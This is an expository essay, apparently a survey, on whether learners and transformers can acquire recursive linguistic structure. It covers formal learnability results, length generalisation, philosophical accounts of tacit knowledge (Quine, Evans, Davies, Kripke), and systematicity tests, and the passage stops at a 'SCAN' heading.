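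Clark and Lappin agree with Heinz that the choice of distributions matters, but they disagree with him about whether to restrict the data or the languages. Heinz doubts that a single fixed distribution generates every sentence a person hears in a lifetime. Clark and Lappin defend the assumption as an idealisation that works for large amounts of data. In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi did without a fixed distribution, but their ideal learner relies on calculations that no computer can carry out.

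Heinz prefers to look for narrow classes of languages that a learner can learn from examples in any order, because these might explain why human languages have the patterns they do. No known language puts an even number of adjectives after the noun and an odd number before it. Chater and Vitányi's learner would pick up this rule given enough examples. Heinz expects that children never would, but calls this a hypothesis.

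Even if children can learn only a narrow class of languages, that doesn't show that they have innate knowledge of its boundaries. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, illustrate this with a learner that memorises every string it hears. After 1,000 examples, it can't have learned a language of a million strings, but nothing in its design sets a maximum size. The class of languages it can learn results from how it works and how much data it gets.

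### The difficulty of finding the grammar

Computing time can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of data, as it is in breaking secret codes. A finite automaton with five states can recognise the toy language, including one state for strings that already contain an error. There are about 10^47 five-state automata over a vocabulary of 13 words. By the PAC formula for finite classes, about 2,250 labelled strings are enough to get the error below 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, but no learner could check all those automata one by one.

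In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that code-breaking problems can be hidden in an automaton's structure, so no efficient method can learn all automata unless certain codes that experts consider secure can be broken. This holds even if the learner gets labelled examples of both valid and invalid strings. In 1994, Kearns and colleagues published a related result about automata that generate strings at random. Clark points out that this result applies to the standard proposed for children, where the learner receives only valid strings.

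These worst-case results show that some automata are hard to learn, but not that the grammars of human languages are among them. Clark points out that people design codes to be hard to crack, whereas languages have presumably evolved to be easy to learn, and therefore looks for a property that separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

One candidate is distinguishability. Dana Ron, Yoram Singer and Naftali Tishby showed in 1995 that a learner can efficiently learn a class of probabilistic automata if, for any two states, the probability of some string as a continuation differs by at least μ. Their automata had no loops, so they generated only finite languages, but Clark and Franck Thollard later extended the method to automata with loops. In the toy language, the hardest states to tell apart are those at the start of a sentence and just after "says". "Ann sleeps" has a probability of 0.09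 from the start and zero after "says", so μ is 0.09. Learning time grows polynomially in 1/μ, so the toy language is an easy case.

Limiting the number of possible grammars isn't enough to make learning efficient. Chomsky proposed in the 1980s that children only have to set a small number of innate switches, or parameters. But Clark notes that the functions in the 1994 hardness proof also have a fixed number of two-way switches. Learning can be quick if each switch has an effect that is easy to detect in the data, but it may be impossible in practice if the effects depend on each other in complicated ways.

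### Producing valid sentences

A learner might be able to produce correct sentences without ever identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) keep Gold's rules but change the task. After each example sentence, the learner must output a string it hasn't yet seen, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the language. It gets no feedback on its outputs. *Language Generation in the Limit* proves that one algorithm can do this for any list of infinite languages, including the list of all infinite context-free languages, from which no learner can always identify the right one.

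The languages must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new sentences. The toy class meets this requirement if we exempt sentences in which every name is Ann from each community's depth limit. A community with a limit at depth 1 then rejects "Ann says that Ben says that Carla sleeps" but accepts "Ann says that Ann says that Ann sleeps" and every longer sentence of that form. Gold's teacher can still prevent a learner from finding the limit, but a learner that always outputs a longer all-Ann sentence than any it has seen will never make a mistake.

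Usually no set of sentences is safe in every language on the list. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how the general algorithm works:

1. At step *n*, it looks at the first *n* languages on the list and discards any that lack a sentence it has seen.
2. Of the rest, it keeps those that lie inside every earlier language that survived step 1.
3. It outputs an unseen string from the last language it has kept.

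Let K be the true language. Only finitely many languages come before K on the list. If one of them lacks a sentence of K, the algorithm rules it out once that sentence appears. Once all such languages are gone, every earlier language that remains contains K, so the algorithm keeps K. Any language it keeps from later in the list lies inside K, so its sentences are valid. The algorithm can therefore generate valid sentences without ever identifying K.

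Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this can reduce breadth, because the algorithm may draw on smaller and smaller parts of K. In the toy example, suppose the unlimited language comes first on the list, followed by the limited ones in order of depth. Once the algorithm has gone far enough down the list, it outputs sentences from the language with the lowest limit that fits the sample. Apart from all-Ann sentences, it never outputs a sentence deeper than those it has heard. It can therefore succeed at generation for ever without the productivity that linguists want to explain. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives a similar example, in which every string is valid but the learner outputs only strings of even length.

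*Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work on breadth, meaning how much of a language a learner can produce. In general, no learner can converge on producing everything in the language that it hasn't yet seen, even if the examples arrive at random. But Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in 2025 that a learner can cover a share of the language that doesn't shrink to zero.

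Arenas and colleagues studied how many examples a learner needs. For any finite list of languages, some fixed number is always enough, but no program can calculate that number from two context-free grammars. Their proof takes any computer program and builds two grammars. If the program stops after *t* steps, the grammars have exactly 2^*t* strings in common. A learner that has seen only those strings can't output a new one that is sure to be valid, since no other string is valid in both languages. It therefore needs more than 2^*t* examples, so calculating a sufficient number would reveal whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. For regular languages, we can calculate a sufficient number, but it is enormous. Their formula gives 2^1,000 for three ten-state automata with a two-symbol alphabet.

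### Learning to sample

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can take any amount of time and leave out most of the language, but Kalavasis and colleagues require efficiency and breadth. In their version, published in November 2026, the valid strings all have the same length, and the learner gets examples drawn uniformly from them. With high probability, it must produce a sampler whose output is within ε of that uniform distribution in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of strings.

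The definition penalises both invalid strings and the omission of valid ones. The toy language has 10,000 sentences of depth 3. A sampler that always outputs the all-Ann sentence never produces an invalid string, but its distance from the uniform distribution over those sentences is 0.9999. A learner also can't succeed by repeating its training examples unless they cover nearly the whole language.

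The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, as in ordinary PAC learning. Computing time is again the obstacle, and digital signatures show how large it can be. Anyone can check whether a signed message is genuine, but a learner that saw some signed messages and then produced new ones would be forging signatures. So if signatures are secure, some languages are easy to recognise but hard for a learner to sample from.

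A 2015 algorithm for learning to sample needed, among other things, an efficient "online" learner, which makes few mistakes even when an adversary chooses the examples. Kalavasis and colleagues construct a class where learning to sample is efficient but online learning is infeasible under a standard cryptographic assumption. They also show that a method for finding a hypothesis that fits a fixed set of labelled examples can replace the online learner, but the algorithm must then be able to sample from the overlap of several candidate languages as well as from each one.

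These results bring the theory of generation closer to practice, but they don't cover generalisation to greater depth. All the strings have the same length, so the learner never has to produce one longer than its examples.

### Length generalisation in transformers

Length generalisation means being correct on inputs longer than any in training. Most of the theory for transformers concerns an idealised learner proposed by Xinting Huang and colleagues in 2025. For each length *n*, this learner is given every input up to length *n* and picks a transformer that is correct on all of them, favouring simple ones. In these transformers, interactions between positions may depend only on the distance between them and must vanish beyond some distance. The learner generalises if, for all large enough *n*, the transformer it picks is also correct on longer inputs.

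Huang and colleagues proved that this happens for tasks programmable in C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the result with a fixed number. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising properly nested brackets up to depth 4. The same short program handles strings of any length by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end.

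Programs in one version of C-RASP, called C-RASP[Pos], can also look back a fixed distance. This is enough to name the sleeper in the toy language, because the sleeper's name is always the word before "sleeps". The theory therefore predicts that the idealised learner will get this right at every depth. It can't keep making the position learner's mistake once *n* reaches 11, because it then sees every 11-word sentence.

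As with Gold's learner, the guarantee doesn't specify when the learner will succeed. Yang and colleagues showed in March 2026 that for transformers with two or more layers, no program can calculate how long the training strings must be. If we could calculate a length by which any two different C-RASP programs of a given size must disagree, we could test whether two programs are equivalent by trying all strings up to that length. But C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers, using the number of times each letter occurs as the value of a variable. For instance, the smallest solution of *x*² = 61*y*² + 1 in positive whole numbers has *x* = 1,766,319,049. A program that accepts only solutions of this equation would give the same answers as one that rejects everything, on all strings of up to a billion letters. No method can tell, for every equation in whole numbers, whether it has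 a solution, so there is no general test for whether two programs are equivalent.

Real transformers store numbers with fixed precision, and for these Yang and colleagues give a bound on how long the training strings need to be. A length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and in the worst case necessary. That is far too long to be practical for any but the smallest programs.

### Working step by step

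Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. With suitable weights, a transformer that does this can carry out any computation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked what it can learn to do on inputs of any length. The answer involves two classes of problems:

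- TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of simple "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most experts believe that the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it.

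Kraus and colleagues proved that if C-RASP[Pos] can produce the chain of thought for a yes-or-no task using a fixed set of symbols, then the task is in TC0. For tasks outside TC0, the idealised learner therefore fails at infinitely many training lengths, for some choice of how much longer the test inputs are than the training inputs. Chain of thought increases the range of tasks a transformer can express, but under these conditions it doesn't extend length generalisation beyond TC0.

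The limit disappears if the supply of symbols can grow. Kraus and colleagues give each position in the input its own label, which they call a signpost, so the model can refer to a position by its label instead of counting to it. The chain of thought also records each change of a stored value, such as "from 0 to 1", so the model doesn't have to find the latest entry. A value that started at 0 is now 1 exactly when there have been more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0. With both devices, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any computer program on inputs of any length.

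They tried this on small transformers with 25 million parameters. In one task, models had to keep track of five objects through a series of rearrangements. Models trained on inputs up to length 30 handled inputs about 1.7 times as long when they had signposts, and did better still when they also recorded changes. In another task, models had to tell whether a string has an even number of 1s. Recording changes was enough for them to reach twice the training length, while the ordinary format failed. Kraus and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will reliably find these solutions.

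### Is structural generalisation impossible for transformers?

Wei uses the TC0 limit to argue that transformers can't learn structural generalisation. By Wei's definition, a system has this ability if it correctly evaluates every expression that a finite set of operations can build, at any depth. A program with the rules written into it meets the definition easily, so the interesting question is whether a system can acquire the ability from finite data. Wei argues as follows:

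1. Wei's fragment of English, with connectives such as "both … and", can express any formula built from "and", "or" and "not".
2. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is among the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the task is outside TC0.
3. By Kraus and colleagues' theorem, a transformer with a fixed set of symbols can't then learn the task with length generalisation, even if it writes out its steps.

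The conclusion depends on the unproved but reasonable assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. Much of complexity theory relies on similar assumptions. The argument has more serious weaknesses.

Nesting alone doesn't make a task hard. Naming the sleeper in the toy language is easy at any depth. Wei attributes the difficulty to operations that join two complex parts, but a fragment with only "both … and" has such operations and is still easy, because a sentence in it is true whenever it doesn't contain "false". Tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements is as hard as evaluating formulas, though it involves no branching. The difficulty depends on the particular operations, so each construction in English would need its own analysis.

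The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it implies that mistakes will occur at some lengths but does not establish how common they will be. Many long formulas can be evaluated from only part of their text. For example, "both false and …" is false whatever comes next. A transformer could therefore evaluate most sentences correctly, at depths far beyond its training, and still fail to meet Wei's definition.

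People don't meet the definition either, unless we disregard their limited memory. Wei disregards it on the grounds that the rules themselves have no maximum depth. But if we excuse people's mistakes at depth 40 because they lack memory rather than knowledge, we need a way to tell which of the two a transformer lacks. The definition doesn't provide one, because it depends only on whether the answers are correct.

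Wei rejects the use of signposts because an unlimited set of symbols is not a finite means. However, the definition limits only the operations and the values they apply to, and signposts are neither. They are labels for places in the text, like line numbers. A real transformer can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it needs only a limited number of signposts. A better objection to the experiment on formulas is that Kraus and colleagues numbered the parts of each formula in the order in which they must be evaluated, so the labels revealed some of the structure. Their theorem doesn't have this problem because it uses left-to-right numbering.

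Wei offers the theorem as an explanation of why systems with built-in rules score higher on the SLOG test than transformers do, but leaves open which of SLOG's categories are hard in the relevant sense. A finite test also can't reveal the limit the theorem describes because, as Wei points out, TC0 includes every finite table of answers. A system confined to TC0 could in principle answer every question on any such test correctly. When a transformer fails at depth 12, the cause must therefore lie in what it learned from its training data, and the theorem doesn't explain why it learned that.

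## What would count as having acquired the structure?

PAC learning, Gold's identification in the limit and Wei's definition of structural generalisation all define success by a learner's results. Linguistic generalisation also requires the learner to use the structure of the sentence to get the right answers. Two learners could give the same answer for every sentence but reach it in different ways, so we need a way to tell whether a learner has acquired the structure or only behaves as if it had. Philosophers have debated this since around 1970, first for human speakers and later for neural networks.

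### Fitting and guiding

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars, one in the Latin tradition and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys from the two schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars therefore fit the speech of all the boys, meaning that they describe it correctly. But each grammar guides only half of the boys, since in Quine's sense a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them.

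Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers were somewhere in between, with rules in mind that they couldn't state. If so, one of two grammars that allow the same sentences could be right and the other wrong. Quine agreed that speakers must have some habit of building sentences in a treelike way, since they can't have learned each sentence separately, but he didn't see how anyone could find out which of two equivalent grammars they were using.

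The toy language has such a rival grammar:

- Sentence → Opening N sleeps
- Opening → Opening N says that
- Opening → (nothing)

These rules produce the same strings as the original two but divide them up differently. In "Carla says that Ann says that Ben sleeps", the original grammar attaches "Carla says that" to the smaller sentence "Ann says that Ben sleeps". The rival first builds "Carla says that Ann says that" and then adds "Ben sleeps". We can't find out which grammar speakers use by asking them which strings are sentences. We could ask them whether "Ann says that Ben sleeps" is a real part of the longer sentence, but Quine described this as a warped circle, because they would have to know what we meant by "real part", which is what we wanted a test for.

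Quine suggested that the inferences people make might be better evidence. For example, someone who hears the sentence and trusts Carla completely will conclude that Ann says that Ben sleeps. The original grammar already has a unit with that meaning, but the rival grammar would need an extra mechanism to produce it.

Chomsky replied, in *Reflections on Language* (1975) and elsewhere, that the usual standards of scientific evidence apply. Many theories fit any finite set of data, in physics as much as in linguistics, and scientists choose between them by looking for more data and considering how well each theory fits with everything else they know. A linguist can use facts about intonation, other languages, or how people process sentences.

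In 1966, Merrill Garrett, Thomas Bever and Jerry Fodor played people pairs of sentences such as "In her hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical" and "Your hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical". They used the same recording from "hope" onwards in both, but the main break comes before "Anna" in the first sentence and after it in the second. When people heard a click during the recording, they tended to report it as closer to the break than it was. Critics argued that this might reflect how people guess where a click was, not how they hear sentences. But even the guesses depended on the structure, since the sounds were identical.

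According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general view is that Chomsky answered Quine successfully, but King disagrees. Chomsky's reply does seem to work when two grammars predict any difference in behaviour, but it doesn't help otherwise. Quine also anticipated the response that every rival to the simplest grammar would be absurdly complicated. In that case, he said, linguists could just choose the simplest grammar, and the claim that speakers have it in mind would add nothing.

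### Evans's language

In 1981, Gareth Evans made the problem more manageable with a language of ten names and ten predicates. The names include "John" and "Harry", and the predicates include "is happy" and "is sad". Each sentence is a name followed by a predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Two theories of what they mean are:

- The list theory has 100 entries, one for each sentence. One entry gives the meaning of "John is happy", another gives the meaning of "John is sad", and so on.
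- The word theory has 20 entries, one for each name and predicate, plus a rule that a name followed by a predicate means that the person has that property.

Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a speaker who has stored the list and a speaker who has learned the words both have zero error under any distribution. No test sentence can distinguish these two speakers, whereas the rule learner and the position learner disagree about deep sentences.

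Evans proposed that speakers tacitly know a theory if they have a separate disposition for each of its entries. As *Interpreting Images*, a chapter comparing pictures with language, explains, this has to mean more than a tendency to give certain answers. Someone who has memorised the list also takes every sentence with "John" in it to be about John. Evans therefore required that a single state in the speaker help to cause all ten of those judgements. The two speakers will then differ in how they learn, forget and change their minds:

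| What happens | Speaker with word entries | Speaker with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all ten sentences about John, then learns "Harry is happy" | Understands the other nine sentences about Harry | Still has to learn the other nine |
| Loses one entry, for example through brain damage | Loses ten sentences | Loses one sentence |
| Finds out from one sentence that "happy" means something else | Reinterprets ten sentences | Reinterprets one sentence |

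A speaker with the word theory can learn all 100 sentences from 19 well-chosen ones: the ten about John, and "is happy" with each of the other nine names. A speaker with a list has to learn the other 81 separately.

Loss can be just as informative. Suppose a patient can no longer understand ten sentences, and all ten contain "John". If the patient had memorised the sentences as a list and lost ten entries at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate would be about one in 870 billion.

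### Davies's common cause

The philosopher Martin Davies made Evans's idea more precise in 1987. On his first analysis, a speaker tacitly knows a theory only if the causes of the speaker's judgements follow the same pattern as the entries in the theory. In the word theory, the entries that give the meanings of "John is happy" and "Harry is sad" also give the meaning of "Harry is happy". So if a speaker tacitly knows the word theory, whatever makes them understand the first two sentences must also be enough to make them understand the third.

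Davies then found a counterexample in which a person's brain has 100 compartments, each storing the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. If the supply to John's row stops, the person loses all ten sentences about John, just as someone with word entries would. The open supply lines to Harry's row and the "is happy" column also help to explain why the person understands "Harry is happy". On the first analysis, this person therefore has the word theory, although the brain contains only a list.

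Davies added a condition about revision to exclude this case. If the person learns that one sentence about John is actually about someone else, the other nine compartments don't change. In a speaker who tacitly knows the word theory, a change to one judgement must come with corresponding changes to the others.

Revision can also distinguish the word theory from a very similar one that has no general rule of combination. In that theory, the entry for each predicate, such as "is sad", specifies what a name followed by that predicate means. Suppose a speaker decides that "John is happy" describes how John was yesterday, because of a mistake about how the words combine. The speaker's interpretation of all 100 sentences changes if there is a general rule, but only that of the ten with "is happy" if there isn't.

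The blog essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) asks why someone couldn't construct another nutrient story that satisfies the condition about revision. We could, for instance, imagine a brain mechanism that copies each correction to the other compartments in the same row. But this mechanism would have to pick out the sentences that share a name and treat them alike, so it would be a common cause of the kind Davies was looking for, at least for corrections.

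Evans's language has no clauses inside clauses, so it concerns systematicity and not productivity. To apply the test to the toy language, we ask whether the same internal state produces the answers at every depth. The position learner has separate entries for sentences of two, five and eight words, so changing its five-word entry doesn't affect its answers to eight-word sentences. If we make the rule learner pick the name after "sleeps" instead of the one before it, its answers change at every depth. This would tell the two learners apart without using sentences deeper than 2, whereas a test of their answers alone would need rare sentences. It would not show how far the common cause extends beyond the depths we examined.

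### Explicit, tacit or neither

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses Davies's work to distinguish three ways a system can be related to a rule:

- A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up when needed. Cyc, an AI system with a hand-written database of facts and rules, works like this.
- A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no such statement, but some internal structure does the work that the rule describes and so explains the behaviour.
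- A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, whatever the reason. An image classifier that has seen only cats with pointy ears and slit pupils and dogs with floppy ears and round pupils conforms to a rule about ears and also to one about pupils.

We could find out which of the classifier's two rules predicts better by showing it a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils. But as Budding points out, the better rule would still only describe the classifier's behaviour. To explain it, we need to know what happens inside the classifier.

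In 1990, Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge in neural networks. The inputs and outputs must stand for something. The network must be causally systematic, which means that inputs with a common pattern of meaning go through a common process. Those inputs must also share some physical property that sets off the process. Davies called this last condition syntactic structure, although it has nothing to do with grammar in the usual sense.

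Davies argued that the connectionist networks of the time failed the last condition. These networks represented a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varied with the context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" might have a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Without a pattern common to all uses of "coffee", nothing in the input guarantees that they go through the same process. He concluded that such networks lack causal systematicity and therefore tacit knowledge.

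A grammar could still be a useful description of a network like that. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses Paul Smolensky's view that a theory of competence is like Newton's physics. Such a theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour well, but does not describe what causes it. The paper compares this with a "rogue" model, in which one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, actually embodies the knowledge. Two networks could therefore give much the same answers even if only one contained anything like the grammar.

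### Can a language model pass?

Budding thinks language models can meet Davies's conditions if we relax the last one. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and tokens with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Budding argues that inputs with related meanings don't need to share an identical property, as long as their vectors are close enough for the network to process them in the same way.

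In a 2022 study of how language models store facts, Kevin Meng and colleagues disrupted a model's internal activity until it could no longer correctly complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restored the activity bit by bit to see which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. They then changed weights in one of these layers so that the model would complete the sentence with "Rome".

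After the edit, the model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. If it had stored each sentence separately, only the targeted sentence would have changed. Budding takes this result as preliminary evidence that all the sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is have a common cause. It is the kind of evidence Quine had asked for, because it can distinguish between two systems that give the same answers.

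Budding acknowledges several weak points. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings, and others affected unrelated facts, perhaps because the same parts of the network serve several purposes. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in places where the tracing method had not located the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally stores the fact there. The fact may also be spread over several layers. The models were early ones, such as GPT-J from 2021, though Budding expects later models to be at least as likely to pass.

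The relaxed condition is also weak, because closeness can't by itself determine which inputs go through the same process. "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar vectors because both are European capitals, but a model has to give different answers about them. For single words, the relaxation may not be necessary. In GPT-J, a token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, and only the later layers adjust it to its context, so "coffee" does have a constant property at the input. The difficulty is with rewordings that share no important words, where the argument rests almost entirely on the results of the edits.

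A larger gap is that the location of the Eiffel Tower is a fact, not a rule for building sentences. Budding chose to study facts, and thinks the evidence that language models represent grammar is already fairly robust. But showing that a model has one shared entry for a fact is more like showing that Evans's speaker has an entry for "John" than showing that the speaker has the rule that combines names with predicates. To test for the "says that" rule, we would have to find whatever handles it in sentences of depth 1, change it, and see whether the answers at depths 2 and 3 changed in the same way.

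### Kripke's sceptic

Quine's problem was about evidence. Saul Kripke raised a more radical one in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the source of the "quus" example. Kripke's sceptic lets us know everything about a person's past behaviour and state of mind, and argues that we still won't find any fact that makes the person's rule "plus" and not "quus". The person's past sums fit both rules, and the sceptic has an answer to each of the other obvious suggestions:

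- The person may have learned an instruction, such as "count both heaps together". But "count" raises the same problem, because it could mean something that gives a different result for large heaps.
- The person is disposed to give certain answers in future. But people don't live long enough to add sufficiently large numbers, and they are also disposed to make mistakes. A rule determines what the answer should be, and a disposition only determines what it will be.
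- A calculator seems to have the rule built in. But real calculators have limited capacity and can break, and whether an odd result is a fault depends on what the designer intended.

Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, proposed that we count people as following a rule when their answers agree often enough with their community's.

The sceptic's argument also applies to Davies's common cause. Suppose we find a component that handles "says that" correctly up to depth 40 and fails at 41. We could describe it as having the unlimited rule and too little memory, or as having a rule that stops at 40. With an artificial system, we can sometimes add memory without changing anything else. If the component then handles depth 80 correctly, the unlimited rule is the more natural description. Kripke would answer that this only shows what the enlarged system does, and that we have assumed it follows the same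 rule as the original.

That may be a good reply to someone who wants a fact that fixes the correct answer for every possible sentence. But if no finite fact can do that, no fact about people does either, so the argument gives no reason to credit speakers with a grammar and deny one to neural networks. Davies's test is meant only to find out whether a single mechanism explains the answers across a range of cases. Kripke's sceptic doesn't show that this question has no answer.

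### Is it knowledge?

Stich (1971) argues in *What Every Speaker Knows* that speakers, simply as speakers, know nothing interesting about their language. They know how to speak it, but they don't have to know that any particular rule holds. For Stich, a grammar can describe speakers accurately even if they don't know the grammar. People who know something have usually thought about it at some point, will normally say it is true if asked, and can understand a statement of it. None of this is true of most English speakers when it comes to the rule that a determiner, an adjective and a noun can form a noun phrase.

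Thomas Nagel proposed in 1969 that speakers can recognise a rule "from the inside" when someone explains it to them, much as patients in psychoanalysis come to recognise a motive they were unaware of. Stich doubts that speakers would recognise the technical rules of a real grammar in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if they did, this wouldn't show that they use the rules in ordinary conversation.

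Evans didn't think that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. People who believe that some food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as avoiding the food, warning their families, or eating a tiny amount every day to build up resistance. A rat that once got sick from the food only avoids it. Tacit knowledge of a word entry is closer to the rat's state, because the speaker can use it only to speak and understand. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge isn't any form of knowledge.

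This seems a fair criticism of the word "knowledge". But Davies's conditions are about causes and don't require the speaker to have any beliefs, so we could drop the word and apply them as before.

Michael Devitt's objection affects more than the terminology. Devitt considers linguistic competence a skill, like swimming, and distinguishes the rules that describe sentences from the rules that a speaker's mind uses to produce them. A honeybee's dance follows rules that connect its angle and length to the position of food, but biologists can know those rules without knowing how a bee's brain produces the dance. According to King, this offers a third way that takes Quine's criticisms seriously without destroying generative grammar. On this view, a speaker's mental processes only have to produce sentences that obey the grammar. By that standard, someone who had memorised the whole of Evans's list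 would be fully competent in that language. We would need a separate argument to show that such a person lacked anything important, and the best one is probably that they could not cope if the language gained an eleventh name.

### Human tests and machine learners

Most evidence about language models comes from their answers, often to tests that psychologists and linguists designed for people. In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Callegari and Simonsen (2026) argue that such tests can measure what a model does but are not evidence of competence like a person's. Their reason is that traditional linguistic tests probe human competence, and language models neither learn as people do nor have competence in the human sense. Similarly, we can't infer from an aeroplane's flight that it flies the way a bird does.

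Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, give a related warning about what they call unlicensed generalisations. A good score on one task may indicate a broader ability in people, but we can't assume that it does in a model. If a person understood all 100 sentences of Evans's language after a short lesson, we would reasonably assume that they had learned the words. A computer can store 100 sentences in an instant, so we could infer almost nothing about how it works from the same score.

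Failure can be misleading too, because a language model may have an ability that a particular test doesn't bring out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of Maha, who could find her way without a map or get lost with one, so her performance doesn't tell us whether she has one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that can't answer in the required format but give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The book also notes that people often get instructions and practice questions, while models get neither.

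*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) objects to testing learners by asking them to judge explicitly whether sentences are grammatical. Young children speak long before they can make such judgements, so using a language can't require that ability. Models that have only learned to predict text can't make these judgements either, although the probabilities they give to sentences do reflect grammaticality.

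The tests may also be based on a wrong account of how people generalise. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) notes that researchers keep testing whether models have learned rules of syntax, meaning and composition. If human speakers rely on something looser, such as the many overlapping patterns that usage-based linguists describe, a model could fail a test of strict rules and still generalise much as people do.

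Callegari and Simonsen are right that a matching score doesn't show that a model and a person work alike, but Davies's test doesn't rely on such a comparison. A researcher can look for a common cause inside a network without assuming that the brain contains a similar one. Human tests may also have another use. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, use language models as stand-ins for theories on which people have little built-in knowledge specific to language. They ask whether such a learner could acquire a given pattern from a given body of text. This is a question about learning, so it doesn't require the model to be a speaker.

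### What each account would accept

Suppose that a learner has answered every question we have put to it about the toy language. To show that it has acquired the "says that" rule, each account would accept different evidence:

- Quine: the correct answers show that its behaviour fits the rule. To show that the rule guides it, the learner must also be able to state the rule.
- Chomsky: any data that this rule explains better than its rivals do, including the learner's mistakes and the order in which it learned things.
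- Evans: the learner hears a new name once and can use it at every depth, or an injury affects "says that" at every depth together.
- Davies: a single internal cause is at work at every depth we can examine, and correcting the learner at one depth corrects it at the others.
- Budding: changes inside the network have roughly this effect, even if there are exceptions and the inputs are only similar.
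- Kripke's sceptic: no fact about the learner alone, only continued agreement with a community that uses the rule.
- Stich: for knowledge of the rule, the learner must understand a statement of it and be ready to assert it.
- Devitt: for competence, a reliable skill in producing and understanding the sentences, however the learner does it.
- Callegari and Simonsen: if the learner is a language model, its answers are evidence of what it can do, but not of competence in the human sense.

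## Do neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts?

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished systematicity from productivity while arguing against the idea that neural networks could be models of the mind. The debate they started has led to a series of tests of whether a network can handle sentences that recombine words and structures from its training.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

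Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, remark that it would be odd to find a person who understood "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that minds work with symbols. If a mind has separate symbols for "dogs", "chase" and "cats", and a rule that combines any subject, verb and object, the same symbols and rule let it understand both sentences.

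An ordinary neural network has no such rule built into its design. We can train it to understand both sentences or only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network that isn't systematic is a poor model of the mind, while one that is systematic because its units carry out the operations of a symbol system merely implements that system. The explanation then lies in the symbols, and the network is only the hardware, like the circuits of a computer running a program.

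According to Griffiths and colleagues, most critics replied either that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that people are less systematic than they claimed. Paul Smolensky denied that the dilemma covered all the options. In 1994, Robert Hadley reviewed the networks of the time and found none as systematic as people. Behavioural tests can show whether a network is systematic, but not whether it implements a symbol system, which depends on what happens inside it.

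### Withholding combinations

Suppose we want to know whether a learner of the toy language can handle Jack in a new role. A random sample of 1,000 sentences will contain about eleven with "Jack says". If we split the sample at random into a training set and a test set, the learner will almost certainly see both "Jack sleeps" and "Jack says" in training. To test systematicity, we remove every sentence with "Jack says" from the training set, keep those with "Jack sleeps", and test the learner on sentences with "Jack says". These sentences have probability zero under the new training distribution, so PAC guarantees don't cover them.

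A weakness of this design is that a learner that pays attention to frequencies could reasonably infer that Jack never speaks. If Jack could say things like everyone else, the chance that 1,000 random sentences would never show it is about one in 63,000. A child could similarly infer a depth limit from never hearing deep sentences. English does have such gaps. "Emma gave the museum the book" is fine, but "Emma donated the museum the book" isn't, and children have to learn this somehow. *COGS* mentions this example and deliberately tests only cases where the generalisation is correct, so to pass, a learner must assume that the gap in its training data is an accident. This assumption is safer for rare words, since a name that occurs only once is bound to be missing from most positions.

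### SCAN

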